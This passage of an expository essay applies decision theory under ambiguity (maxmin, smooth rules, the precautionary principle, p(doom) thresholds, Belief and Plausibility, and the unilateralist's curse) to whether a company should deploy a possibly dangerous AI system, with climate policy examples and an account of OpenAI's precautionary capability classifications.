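Aversion to ambiguity does not always favour caution when a board's advisers dispute the probability of a catastrophe. In the running example, the maxmin rule, which ranks acts by their worst reasonable forecast, favours not deploying, partly because not deploying was worth 0 whichever forecast was right. But aversion to ambiguity can favour the bolder course if the present situation has disputed dangers of its own, or if nobody knows how well a precaution works.

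### Why familiar risks look safer

Ellsberg's own rule combines an act's expected utility on the best estimate of the probabilities with its lowest expected utility on any reasonable estimate. He noticed that the rule tends to favour the status quo, because people usually have more confidence in the odds of a familiar activity than in those of an innovation, so the two figures are closer together for the familiar activity. He thought the rule would often favour current strategies "even perhaps at high risk", and that this would recommend it to some people and discredit it with others.

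Suppose the company already runs an older system that has a well-established 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the same utilities as the new one. Keeping it has an expected utility of 1 − 20 × 0.1 = −1. The new system, which would replace it, has an expected utility of 0.58 on the best estimate and −3 on the worst forecast. With Ellsberg's ρ at 0.5, the new system scores −1.21, so the company keeps the old one, even though its best estimate of the risk is 10% for the old system and 2.108% for the new one. It would switch only if ρ were above about 0.56.

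Ellsberg added that people who feel confident in the familiar may be deceiving themselves, because they overlook some of its dangers. If the company's engineers admit that the old system's risk could be as high as 20%, though their best estimate is still 10%, the old system scores −2 and the company replaces it. A company that investigates only the new system will tend to keep the old one, because it has not looked for reasons to doubt the old system's figures.

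### When doing nothing is ambiguous too

Now suppose there is no older system, but not deploying leaves another hazard in place, such as a pandemic that the AI system could prevent. Experts put the probability of this hazard anywhere from 0 to 25%, the loss is again 19, and deployment would eliminate the hazard. The lowest expected utility of not deploying is 0.25 × (−19) = −4.75. The lowest for deploying is still −3, so a company that follows the maxmin rule deploys. It would deploy whenever the top of the range for the other hazard was above about 15.8%.

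Expected utility theory still favours deploying, so the two rules agree here, but they can disagree. Suppose the company gives the 20% forecast 30% of the weight instead of 10%, so that deploying has an expected utility of −0.22. Suppose it also thinks there is a 98% chance that the other hazard does not exist and a 2% chance that its probability is 25%, so that not deploying has an expected utility of about −0.10. Expected utility theory now favours not deploying. The maxmin rule doesn't use these weights, so its scores are still −3 for deploying and −4.75 for not deploying, and the company deploys because it is averse to ambiguity.

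Whether the company deploys depends on how much deployment reduces the pandemic risk. If it only halves that risk, from 25% to 12.5%, the worst case for deploying combines the 12.5% with a 20% risk from the AI system. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.8 × 0.875 = 70%. Deploying then has an expected utility of 0.7 − 0.3 × 19 = −5, which is worse than the −4.75 from holding back, so the company holds back. To justify deployment, the system would have to cut the pandemic risk to less than about 11%.

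An alarmed adviser can still block deployment by forecasting a high risk if the AI system is deployed, but here an enthusiast can also secure deployment by forecasting a high risk if it isn't. The company therefore needs to apply the same standards of evidence to both forecasts.

### Which precautions become more attractive?

Many precautions make an act safer without ruling it out. The smooth rule, which transforms the expected utility on each forecast with a function φ before averaging, helps to predict which of these an ambiguity-averse person will choose. Heal and Millner show that, when deciding on small changes to a plan, such a person behaves like someone who maximises expected utility but replaces the weight wᵢ on forecast i with

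wᵢ φ′(EUᵢ) / Σ wⱼ φ′(EUⱼ),

where φ′ is the slope of φ. The slope is steepest where expected utility is low, so weight moves toward the forecasts that are worst for the current plan. Ambiguity aversion therefore adds to the appeal of a precaution that helps most on those forecasts, and reduces the appeal of one that helps most when things were already likely to go well.

Maxmin has similar effects. Suppose the company has committed to deploying and can choose among three safety measures. The table shows the most utility the company should be willing to give up for each.

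| Safety measure | Expected utility | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk on either forecast | 0.21 | 2 |
| Lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points on either forecast | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Removes the risk if 0.12% is right, does nothing if 20% is right | 0.02 | 0 |

The maxmin company would pay nearly ten times as much for the first measure as a follower of Savage would. It would pay nothing for the third, which is like a test that catches faults only in a system that was already fairly safe.

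These figures are based on the assumption that paying for a measure lowers utility by the same amount whatever happens. Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, studied measures that cost money, which matters more to people after a disaster has made them poorer. Economists distinguish self-insurance, which reduces the loss from a disaster, from self-protection, which makes the disaster less probable. Installing sprinklers in a house is mainly self-insurance, and replacing faulty wiring is self-protection.

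Alary and colleagues assumed that people are unsure how probable one bad outcome is, but know the relative odds of all the others. Ambiguity aversion then increases spending on self-insurance, provided the bad outcome leaves people worse off than the others do on average, after allowing for risk aversion. It also increases what people will pay to eliminate a risk, because that eliminates the ambiguity too.

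Self-protection can go the other way. Suppose someone has wealth w and might lose L, and a measure would lower the probability of the loss by the same small amount on every forecast. For each unit of probability, the person will pay up to

[u(w) − u(w − L)] / [p̂ u′(w − L) + (1 − p̂) u′(w)],

where u is the utility of wealth, u′ is the value of an extra dollar, and p̂ is the probability of loss after ambiguity aversion has shifted the weights. The top line is the benefit of avoiding the loss, which does not depend on p̂. The bottom line is the average value of a dollar, which rises with p̂ because a dollar is worth more to someone who has just lost most of their money.

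For example, a person with $100,000 who might lose $80,000, and whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, would pay about $1,150 to lower the probability of the loss from 10% by one percentage point. If ambiguity aversion makes them act as though the probability were 30%, they would pay about $730 for the same reduction, because they are more reluctant to spend money that they may need badly later.

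This result depends on how the measure works. Arthur Snow showed in 2011 that ambiguity aversion increases self-protection if there are only two outcomes and the measure lowers every candidate probability by the same proportion. Halving the risk takes ten percentage points off the 20% forecast but 0.06 points off the 0.12% forecast, so it narrows the disagreement. Alary and colleagues found the opposite for measures that remove fewer percentage points when the danger is high.

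The effect of ambiguity aversion also depends on timing, because people often pay for prevention long before they find out whether the disaster will happen. For such cases, *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* derives plausible conditions under which ambiguity aversion increases both insurance and self-protection. But people may want less of a precaution if it is unreliable. *Do You Trust Your Insurer?* concludes that ambiguity aversion lowers the amount of cover customers should buy when they are unsure whether their insurer will pay a valid claim.

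### Can ambiguity aversion increase exposure to a risk?

Investors who dislike ambiguity do not always buy less of an asset when its prospects are disputed. Gollier (2009), in *Portfolio choices and asset prices*, gives a counterexample. His investor starts with wealth of 2 and values each unit of wealth above 3 only 30% as much as a unit below it. He can invest in a safe asset, which earns nothing, and a risky one. Two forecasts for the risky asset give the same average gain, 0.4 per unit invested, but one has a wider spread of possible gains and losses. The investor gives that forecast only 5% of the weight.

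Without ambiguity aversion, the investor buys one unit of the risky asset. With strong ambiguity aversion, the purchase rises to 1.204 units, and it approaches 4/3 as the aversion grows without limit. Under the more credible forecast, the best return is 1, so one unit brings wealth to 3 if that return occurs. Under the wider forecast, the most likely return is 0.75, so the investor needs 4/3 units to reach 3. The wider forecast has the lower expected utility, so an ambiguity-averse investor gives it more weight and buys more to reach 3.

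Gollier also proved that this cannot happen if the forecasts can be ranked so that each better forecast makes higher returns more probable relative to lower ones. Any two forecasts can be ranked this way when there are only two possible outcomes, as in the original running example. So if the company can release the system to a fraction of its customers, with the benefits and the risk shrinking in proportion, greater ambiguity aversion never justifies a larger release. Ambiguity aversion favours caution in that example because the alternative has a known value and the forecasts differ only in how likely the bad outcome is.

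### Does ambiguity make saving lives more valuable?

Governments compare safety measures using the value of a statistical life, which is the total a large group of people would pay for a reduction in risk that saves one of them on average. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, the value is $10 million.

*The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion* (Treich, 2010) shows that ambiguity aversion makes people willing to pay more to reduce their risk of death if an extra dollar is worth more to them alive than dead. They act as though death were more probable, so they have less reason to keep money they may not live to spend, which economists call the "dead anyway" effect. In the example of the $80,000 loss, the disaster made money more valuable, so ambiguity aversion discouraged prevention. Human extinction is closer to Treich's case,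 because nobody would be left to use what society had saved.

The effect is small when the risk is small. If money is worthless after death, someone who acts as though a 1% risk were 2% would pay only about 1% more for a given reduction. Treich's numerical example also suggests that ambiguity aversion can't justify the large premium that environmental policymakers seem to pay for reducing ambiguous risks. An earlier version, *The Value of a Statistical Life under Ambiguity Aversion* (2008), adds that ambiguity aversion has an unclear effect on people's efforts to stay safe, because it lowers the cost of those efforts but may also lower their benefit.

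A person's aversion to ambiguity is also different from the amount of ambiguity they face. According to *The Value of a Statistical Life Under Changes in Ambiguity*, an ambiguity-averse person who comes to see a risk as more ambiguous will not necessarily pay more to reduce it. Whether they do also depends on their ambiguity prudence, which concerns how aversion to ambiguity changes as a person's prospects improve. A board that dislikes ambiguity therefore can't assume that a new disagreement among its experts justifies spending more on safety.

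### How much difference does it make to climate policy?

The benefits and costs of cutting greenhouse gas emissions are both disputed. *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, by Millner, Dietz and Heal, uses the smooth rule to study how ambiguity aversion affects the best level of cuts. Heal and Millner report its finding that greater ambiguity aversion favours larger cuts if further cuts always help more under forecasts with lower expected utility, and smaller cuts if they always help more under forecasts with higher expected utility.

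Suppose a programme of emissions cuts would change expected utility from −1 to −1.5 if the climate is not very sensitive to emissions, and from −10 to −6 if it is very sensitive. The programme reduces the gap between the two forecasts from 9 to 4.5, so ambiguity aversion counts in its favour. But if experts agree about the climate and disagree about the cost of cuts, the same programme might change expected utility from −3 to −1 if cuts are cheap, and from −3 to −6 if they are expensive. The programme then increases the gap from 0 to 5, so ambiguity aversion counts against it.

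Millner and colleagues also compared fixed policies in DICE, Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate, using 20 published distributions for climate sensitivity. Heal and Millner report that ambiguity aversion substantially increased the benefit of cutting emissions if damage rises steeply with temperature. Because the policies were fixed, this result does not show how much further a government should cut. It is also hard to know whether damage rises steeply. Heal and Millner point out that the damage formula most economists use has no empirical or theoretical justification, and that the choice of formula matters most at the extreme temperatures that worried Weitzman.

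Lemoine and Traeger (2016), in *Ambiguous tipping points*, considered unknown thresholds beyond which the climate system changes abruptly. They found that ambiguity aversion affects policy through the effect of emissions cuts on the probability of crossing a threshold, and through how much the cuts help before and after the crossing. In their model, ambiguity aversion raised the best tax on carbon dioxide, but "only a little", according to Heal and Millner.

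By comparison, the possibility of tipping points made a large difference. In *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012), Lemoine and Traeger found that it raised the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45% and lowered peak warming by up to 0.5°C. These figures compare models with and without tipping points, so they do not measure the effect of ambiguity aversion. In this case, a government would make a much larger mistake by leaving out tipping points than by including them but ignoring the ambiguity about where the threshold was.

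More recent work confirms that the direction of the effect can vary. *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), an announcement from the scientific publisher KeAi, describes a model with three sources of ambiguity. Aversion to ambiguity about climate sensitivity or economic damage increased the optimal emission cuts, while aversion to ambiguity about what the cuts would achieve for their cost reduced them. In *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, Jensen and Traeger (2022) allowed the decision-maker to learn about climate sensitivity over time. They warn that climate uncertainty affects uncertainty about welfare in a complicated way, which can change both the size and the sign of the effect on policy.

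### Does the precautionary principle forbid everything?

Lawyers and governments often apply the precautionary principle to disputed dangers, and it has weak and strong versions. The weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment forbids governments from postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage on the grounds that full scientific certainty is lacking. A follower of Savage can accept this, since expected utility theory never requires certainty before acting. The 1998 Wingspread Statement has a stronger version, which calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the evidence of cause and effect is incomplete.

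Any such principle needs a threshold for how plausible a threat must be, because someone can always imagine a disaster. A reasonable threshold would exclude the claim that 5G phone networks are destroying people's health and include the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, for which there is good evidence but no agreed probability. Defenders of such principles often demand less evidence when the possible harm is greater, but only for threats that have passed the threshold, because otherwise anyone could stop a project by imagining a worse disaster.

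The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the strong version, taken seriously, forbids every option, because precautions have dangers too. The company with two hazards would have this problem. Deploying might have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and not deploying might have a 25% chance of allowing one. Both threats are serious enough to require precautions, so the principle would forbid both deploying and not deploying.

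The philosopher Daniel Steel answers that a precaution must be proportionate, which means, among other things, that it must not be worse than the danger it prevents. This removes the contradiction, but the company must then compare the two dangers, and the principle alone does not specify how. Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, recommends choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only if reliable probabilities are missing, the decision-maker cares little about gains above the minimum that option guarantees, and the other options could realistically lead to unacceptable outcomes. His version fits a company that has a safe alternative to deploying, but it helps little when every option could end in catastrophe, because no option then guarantees an acceptable minimum.

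### What probability should the threshold use?

Even if everyone agreed on a threshold of, say, 1%, the company would still have to decide which probability to compare with it. The 20% forecast is far above the threshold, but the company thinks there is only a 10% chance that this forecast is right. Multiplying the two figures gives 2%, which is still above the threshold. The philosophers Adam Carter and Martin Peterson raised a puzzle about this method. If the forecast became less credible, the product would fall and might drop below the threshold, yet they thought that greater uncertainty about a danger should make people more cautious.

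One solution is to keep the outcome fixed. If weaker evidence for a forecast makes people more worried, they may be thinking of something worse than the forecast describes. Suppose a model predicts that the sea will rise by at most one metre this century. Doubts about the model are a reason to consider a two-metre rise, but that is a different outcome and needs its own estimate. On this view, a decision-maker should first identify the worst realistic outcome, then treat weaker evidence for it as a reason for less precaution.

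This is only a partial answer, because the product leaves out the risk that remains if the forecast is wrong. That risk can be large when the forecast is reassuring. If the company lowered its confidence in the 0.12% forecast from 90% to 50% and gave the remaining weight to the 20% forecast, the overall probability would rise from 2.108% to about 10%. Whether doubt calls for more caution therefore depends on which forecast the company doubts and what it would believe instead.

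A company that compares this overall probability with the threshold is already using the expected probability. It could instead use the highest realistic forecast, as defenders of the principle often recommend. But then small changes in a forecast's credibility can have large effects. Suppose the company counts a forecast as realistic if it has at least 5% of the weight, and then applies maxmin. If the weight on the 20% forecast fell from 5.1% to 4.9%, the score for deploying would rise from −3 to 0.976, while the expected utility of deploying would rise only from about 0.77 to 0.78.

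Defenders reply that a vague boundary can still be useful, because many cases are clearly on one side or the other. The 5G claims and the Antarctic ice sheet are such cases. A forecast from a minority of qualified experts is harder to classify. If the decision depends on how that forecast is classified, the company should examine the reasons for it more closely before relying on the threshold.

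## Should disagreement among forecasters change a decision to deploy an AI system?

A company that applies the precautionary principle still has to decide which forecasts to take seriously and how much risk to accept. Several researchers have recently proposed more specific approaches for AI, including calculating the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe, disregarding such probabilities in public policy, and asking experts to state how much they don't know. Developers are already making these decisions, and OpenAI has adopted its own practice for dangers that its tests neither confirm nor rule out.

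### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask what risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. The term "p(doom)" is common shorthand for the probability that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity.

Their planner compares two futures. In the first, humans stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year, close to its historical rate. In the second, an AI that can do all economically valuable work takes over the main decisions. If its goals match human interests, consumption grows much faster, for example by 30% a year. If they don't, everyone dies immediately and utility drops to zero. Let W₀ be total welfare in the first future, W₁ total welfare in the second if all goes well, and p the probability that the AI's goals are wrong. The planner should build the AI only if

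(1 − p)W₁ > W₀, which means p < 1 − W₀/W₁.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Growiec and Prettner use the utility function

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

where C is consumption and a higher θ (the Greek letter theta) means that each further increase matters less. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3% a year, they find the following limits.

| θ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
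|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty |
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 45% |
| 1.5 (their preferred value) | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.00115% |

When θ is above 1, growth cannot raise utility past a fixed ceiling. When θ is 1.5, the ceiling is 2, and in their calculation people today already have more than 99% of that. Extinction would therefore destroy nearly everything of value, while even very rapid growth could add very little.

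That last result depends on where the model sets zero utility, which Growiec and Prettner describe as a minimum subsistence level of consumption. Their published limits imply that people now consume about 47,000 times this minimum. If the ratio were 50, the same formulas with θ at 1.5 would give a limit of about 8.8% instead of 0.28%. The 0.28% is therefore much less secure than it looks, even if the rest of the model is right.

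Expected utility is linear in p, as in the running example, so only the expected probability matters, not the spread of forecasts. A planner who used either of that example's forecasts, 0.12% or 20%, as the value of p would permit the AI at θ = 1 and forbid it at θ = 2. Only at θ = 1.5 does the limit fall between the two forecasts, and the expected probability of 2.108% exceeds it. Moving θ from 1 to 2 lowers the limit by a factor of about 40,000, while the two forecasts differ by a factor of less than 170. People who argue about whether to build advanced AI may therefore disagree more because of their values than their predictions.

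However, a published forecast is usually not a value of p. Growiec and Prettner divide the overall probability into four parts:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the probability that such an AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ that they go wrong later and nobody can correct them. To illustrate how superforecasters might arrive at 0.38%, Growiec and Prettner set p₁ at 20% and the other three at 10%. To illustrate Elon Musk's much higher estimates, they raise p₁ to 100% and p₂ to 80% and leave the other two at 10%, which gives 15%. They invented these components, and nobody has asked the forecasters for theirs. In both illustrations, the risk once an AI has taken over is the same, 19%.

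A regulator deciding whether to allow such an AI needs the 19% estimate, because approval would help bring about the events that the superforecasters in this illustration consider unlikely. A developer should likewise ask its advisers for two probabilities of catastrophe, one if it deploys the system and one if it does not. Asking for separate estimates might remove some of the advisers' disagreement.

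Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic preferences would avoid the technology unless it was almost completely safe, and that society should spend far more on safety research. Even with logarithmic utility, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. That figure assumes the whole risk is removed with certainty. To decide how much to spend, a government would also need to know how far research can reduce the risk, which the model does not address.

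### Should governments ignore the estimates?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would reject these comparisons. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government must be able to justify its actions to the public, especially if it restricts people's freedom or places large burdens on some of them. In their view, a probability can help justify a policy only if the forecaster can explain where it came from.

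Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify an estimate of the risk from AI. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to the loss of control over a superintelligent AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts varies with their size, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is to trust forecasters who have been right before, but they think a track record can't show whether someone overestimates very small risks.

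They support this with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Another also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart confidently with a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion with another common rule. Someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million could therefore have an excellent track record.

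This is a good argument against using track records to choose between very small probabilities, but a weaker one against using them to assess a forecast of 20%. The number of forecasts required is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the lowest probability the forecaster will give, so roughly a thousand would be enough to detect exaggeration by someone who never went below 20%. But this test would miss a forecaster who exaggerated only the danger from AI, because it detects only a general habit of exaggeration.

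Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to companies using forecasts in their own decisions. They think governments should reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that are worthwhile across a range of possible risks, even if the risk turns out to be negligible. They also think forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on the labour market, are useful because forecasters can build a meaningful track record on them.

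A regulator who disregards the forecasts still has to allow or prevent a release. In the running example, allowing it is better if the probability of catastrophe is below 5% and worse if it is above, whether or not anyone estimates it. Narayanan and Kapoor decide by placing the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. This resembles Truman Bewley's rule of keeping to the status quo when reasonable probabilities conflict, with the freedom to develop AI as the status quo. One can defend that default on political grounds, and it needs such a defence because unreliable forecasts don't favour either side.

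In a comment beneath the essay, a reader argues that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor are not entitled to claim that restrictions would probably increase it. The reader accepts that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but asks why they should not also have to help if it is high.

The difference matters for expensive precautions. The safety measure described earlier, which halves the risk of catastrophe, is worth 0.012 if the 0.12% forecast is right and 2 if the 20% forecast is right. At a cost of 0.01, it is worthwhile on either forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor could support it. At a cost of 0.1, it loses 0.088 on the lower forecast, so it fails their test that a policy must make sense even when the risk is negligible. A regulator who weighted the forecasts as the company does would still require it, because its average benefit is 0.21. Narayanan and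 Kapoor's test allows the lowest forecast alone to rule out any costly precaution, just as maxmin allows the highest forecast alone to rule out deployment.

### Should experts report their ignorance separately?

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) keeps numerical estimates but wants more of them. Lohn imagines someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and asks how likely the next roll is to show a star.

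Three of the six sides are visible, and one of them has a star. The evidence in favour of a star therefore amounts to 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. A person who has to state a probability might answer 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, and it would disappear if the person saw the other three sides.

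An expert can describe an AI risk with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. The corresponding probability is C/(C + N). An expert whose numbers are 0.25, 0.75 and 0 puts the probability of catastrophe at 25%, and so does one whose numbers are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. But the first expert claims to know all that matters about the risk, while the second has hardly any evidence either way.

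For a single decision without further information, a follower of Savage would treat these two experts alike. The second expert's answer is more useful to a company that can still investigate, because it suggests that there is much left to discover. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. The answers could help show where experts disagree. Two groups might see equally little evidence that a catastrophe will happen and differ only in how confident they are that it won't.

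Combining several experts' answers is harder. Lohn describes two rules for cases where the experts' evidence is independent. Both multiply the experts' numbers to find where they agree and where they conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up what is left, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. For example, one of the company's two advisers might give 0.0012, 0.9988 and 0, and the other 0.2, 0.8 and 0, where the final 0 means that the adviser claims no ignorance.

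| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on catastrophe | 0.0012 × 0.2 | 0.00024 |
| Agreement on no catastrophe | 0.9988 × 0.8 | 0.79904 |
| Conflict | 0.0012 × 0.8 + 0.9988 × 0.2 | 0.20072 |

Dempster's rule gives a probability of 0.00024/0.79928, or 0.03%, which is lower than either adviser's estimate because the rule starts from even odds and treats both advisers as having independent evidence against a catastrophe. The company would deploy based on this result. Yager's rule gives a Belief of 0.024% and a Plausibility of 20.1%. This range includes the 5% break-even point, so the company would need another rule to choose.

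Lohn acknowledges that the combination rules can give very different and sometimes paradoxical results, and that experts' statements about their ignorance may be no more accurate than their probability estimates. The proposal is useful mainly as a way to communicate uncertainty. A board given the Belief and Plausibility of a catastrophe would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

A related proposal, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), would have decision-makers document why they think a system is safe before they deploy it. They would identify and explain any disagreement between outside sources and their own reasoning, state what they don't understand and whether it matters, and show that they can explain, challenge and revise the safety argument themselves. Barrett and colleagues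 worked through this for a fictional robotics company and designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but have not yet tried the tests on anyone.

Under such a policy, a company that averaged forecasts of 0.12% and 20% would also have to explain why one adviser's figure is more than 160 times the other's. This requirement might not change the decision, but it would help auditors judge it and make it harder for the company to exclude an inconvenient forecast without giving a reason.

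### Planning without weighting the scenarios

Governments can also prepare for AI disasters without deciding how probable each one is. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that pandemic influenza topped the United Kingdom's list of risks from 2008 to 2020. The country's preparations were ineffective against COVID-19, partly because people without symptoms could spread it. The paper therefore recommends that governments ask which abilities would help in many crises.

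The method uses 28 scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. The scenarios in each group were chosen to be as different as possible, not because they seemed likely. For each action a government might take, such as cutting off an AI system's computing power, raters judge whether it would address a need in the scenario, whether the government could do it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate how effective the action would be and how much harm it would do to others.

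A government can then apply different decision rules to the same ratings. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which an action helps without causing serious harm, and another rule considers only the worst scenarios. In a pilot, bringing government institutions together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The exception was a rule that counts only the scenarios in which an action could stop the crisis. Under that rule, bringing institutions together qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system qualified in 32%, more than any other action.

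If the rules still agree after further testing, a government could begin these preparations before settling its dispute about probabilities. The evidence is thin so far. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of 65 possible actions, each at most twice, and say they consider the ranking tentative.

They also recognise that leaving out weights is not neutral, because each kind of scenario then counts in proportion to how many times it is listed. The United States once based its emergency planning on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so preparations for terrorism dominated the resulting plans. A company that applied the method to its own release would have the same difficulty. With one scenario for an optimistic forecast and one for a pessimistic forecast, deployment helps in one case out of two. If someone splits the optimistic scenario into three versions, deployment helps in three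 cases out of four, without any new evidence.

Searching for no-regret options was designed as a method for crisis preparation, and it is more useful for choosing safeguards than for approving a release. Being able to detect misuse or shut a system down quickly is valuable whichever forecast is right. Deployment is worthwhile under one forecast and harmful under the other, so the method can't settle whether to go ahead.

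### When a developer can't rule out a danger

OpenAI has had to choose safeguards without knowing how dangerous its models were. Its internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biological capability, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the system met the threshold. It released the system with new safeguards, which Fortune (2025) reports included refusing requests that might help someone make a bioweapon and flagging suspicious requests for expert review. OpenAI later classified gpt-5-thinking as High, again saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold.

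OpenAI handled its coding models differently. It described both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex as "very capable" in cybersecurity but below the High threshold. Alongside GPT-5.2-Codex, it also tried giving invited security professionals more permissive models, according to VentureBeat. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not "rule out the possibility" that the model had reached the threshold. Paying ChatGPT users could immediately use the model for ordinary programming. But Fortune's *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* reports that OpenAI held back full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale. The following month, OpenAI extended its safeguards for High cyber capability to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

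In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the cybersecurity level above High. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. At the start of September it classified Astra as Critical and began a limited release, giving only a small group of testers access to the full cyber abilities. The company later judged that the precaution had been justified.

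In Lohn's terms, a company that waits for definitive evidence responds to Belief, while one that acts on what it can't rule out responds to Plausibility. OpenAI's choice of safeguards resembles maxmin, because the company assumes the worst about what a model can do and chooses precautions to match. But it does not apply maxmin to the release as a whole, which would require also assuming the worst about whether the safeguards work and might lead it to release nothing.

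Expected utility theory could recommend the same practice. Suppose the safeguards reduce utility by 0.02 and would prevent an expected loss of 2 if a model has the dangerous ability. They are worthwhile whenever the probability that it has the ability is above 1%. A company could reasonably summarise this as acting because it "cannot rule out" the ability. If the probability were 0.1%, expected utility theory would not recommend the safeguards, but maxmin would still require them as long as the company counted the possibility as reasonable.

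No test can completely exclude a dangerous ability, so the practice needs a standard for ruling one out. OpenAI must have had one in mind when it decided that GPT-5.2-Codex was below the threshold. Without a published figure, outsiders can't tell whether a new classification reflects a more capable model or a stricter standard. The company's own descriptions have also varied, with Fortune (2026) quoting its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits" High, while the official account said only that it might.

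Reactions to the first precautionary classification were mixed. *Risky Business*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, recommended it as an example for other developers. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post by a writer whose website analyses companies' safety claims, noted that OpenAI had not said whether it had the security controls that its framework requires at the High level. A cautious label protects people only if the company carries out the measures that go with it, and outsiders often cannot check whether it has.

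### When the most optimistic developer decides

If several developers can each deploy a similar AI system, any one of them can expose everyone to the risk of catastrophe, whatever the others decide. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, then researchers at Oxford, called this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even if every developer is careful and wants what is best for humanity, because the developer that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to deploy.

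Suppose five developers are considering the same system. It is equally likely to be good, meaning a 1% risk of catastrophe, or bad, meaning a 10% risk. With the utilities of the running example, deploying a good system is worth 0.8 and deploying a bad one is worth −1. Each developer investigates separately and reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time.

| Who decides | Chance of deployment if good | Chance of deployment if bad | Average value |
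|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 80% | 20% | 0.22 |
| Any one of the five | almost 100% | 67% | 0.06 |
| A majority of the five | 94% | 6% | 0.35 |
| All five together | 33% | 0.03% | 0.13 |

With five independent developers, the average value is much lower than with one, even though each investigates equally well. With ten, it would be slightly negative, so the world would be better off if nobody could deploy the system. The problem is smaller if the developers rely on the same evidence, because they then tend to make the same mistakes, and five developers who always agree are no more dangerous than one.

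Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that developers could share their evidence before they act, and could also agree to follow a vote or the decision of a common authority. In the example, a majority vote does better than any single developer because it combines five investigations. Giving each developer a veto also prevents nearly all bad deployments, but it prevents two thirds of the good ones because the most pessimistic developer decides.

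A developer can also correct for the curse on its own, by considering what the others' decisions not to deploy imply about the system. Suppose one developer's investigation is favourable, but the other four have investigated and decided not to deploy. Its own result multiplies the odds that the system is good by four, and each of the other results divides them by four. If the odds were even at the start, they fall to 1 to 64, so the system is almost certainly bad and the developer should hold back too. This reasoning applies only if the others studied a similar system and declined because of the danger, not if they simply haven't built one yet.

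Because of the curse, an industry whose members all act independently in effect follows the most optimistic forecast. If one developer believes the 0.12% forecast and four believe the 20% forecast, the first will deploy even if the other four hold back. Growiec and Prettner add that the few people likely to make these decisions seem unusually willing to accept existential risk, so the developer most willing to deploy may differ from the public in its values as well as its forecast.

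### What if rivals will deploy anyway?

A developer might argue that holding back achieves nothing if a rival is about to deploy, but that depends on how much risk its own deployment would add. Suppose each developer's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival is certain to deploy. If the developer holds back, it gains nothing and is still exposed to the rival's risk, so its expected utility is −1.9. If it also deploys, its expected utility depends on how the two risks are related.

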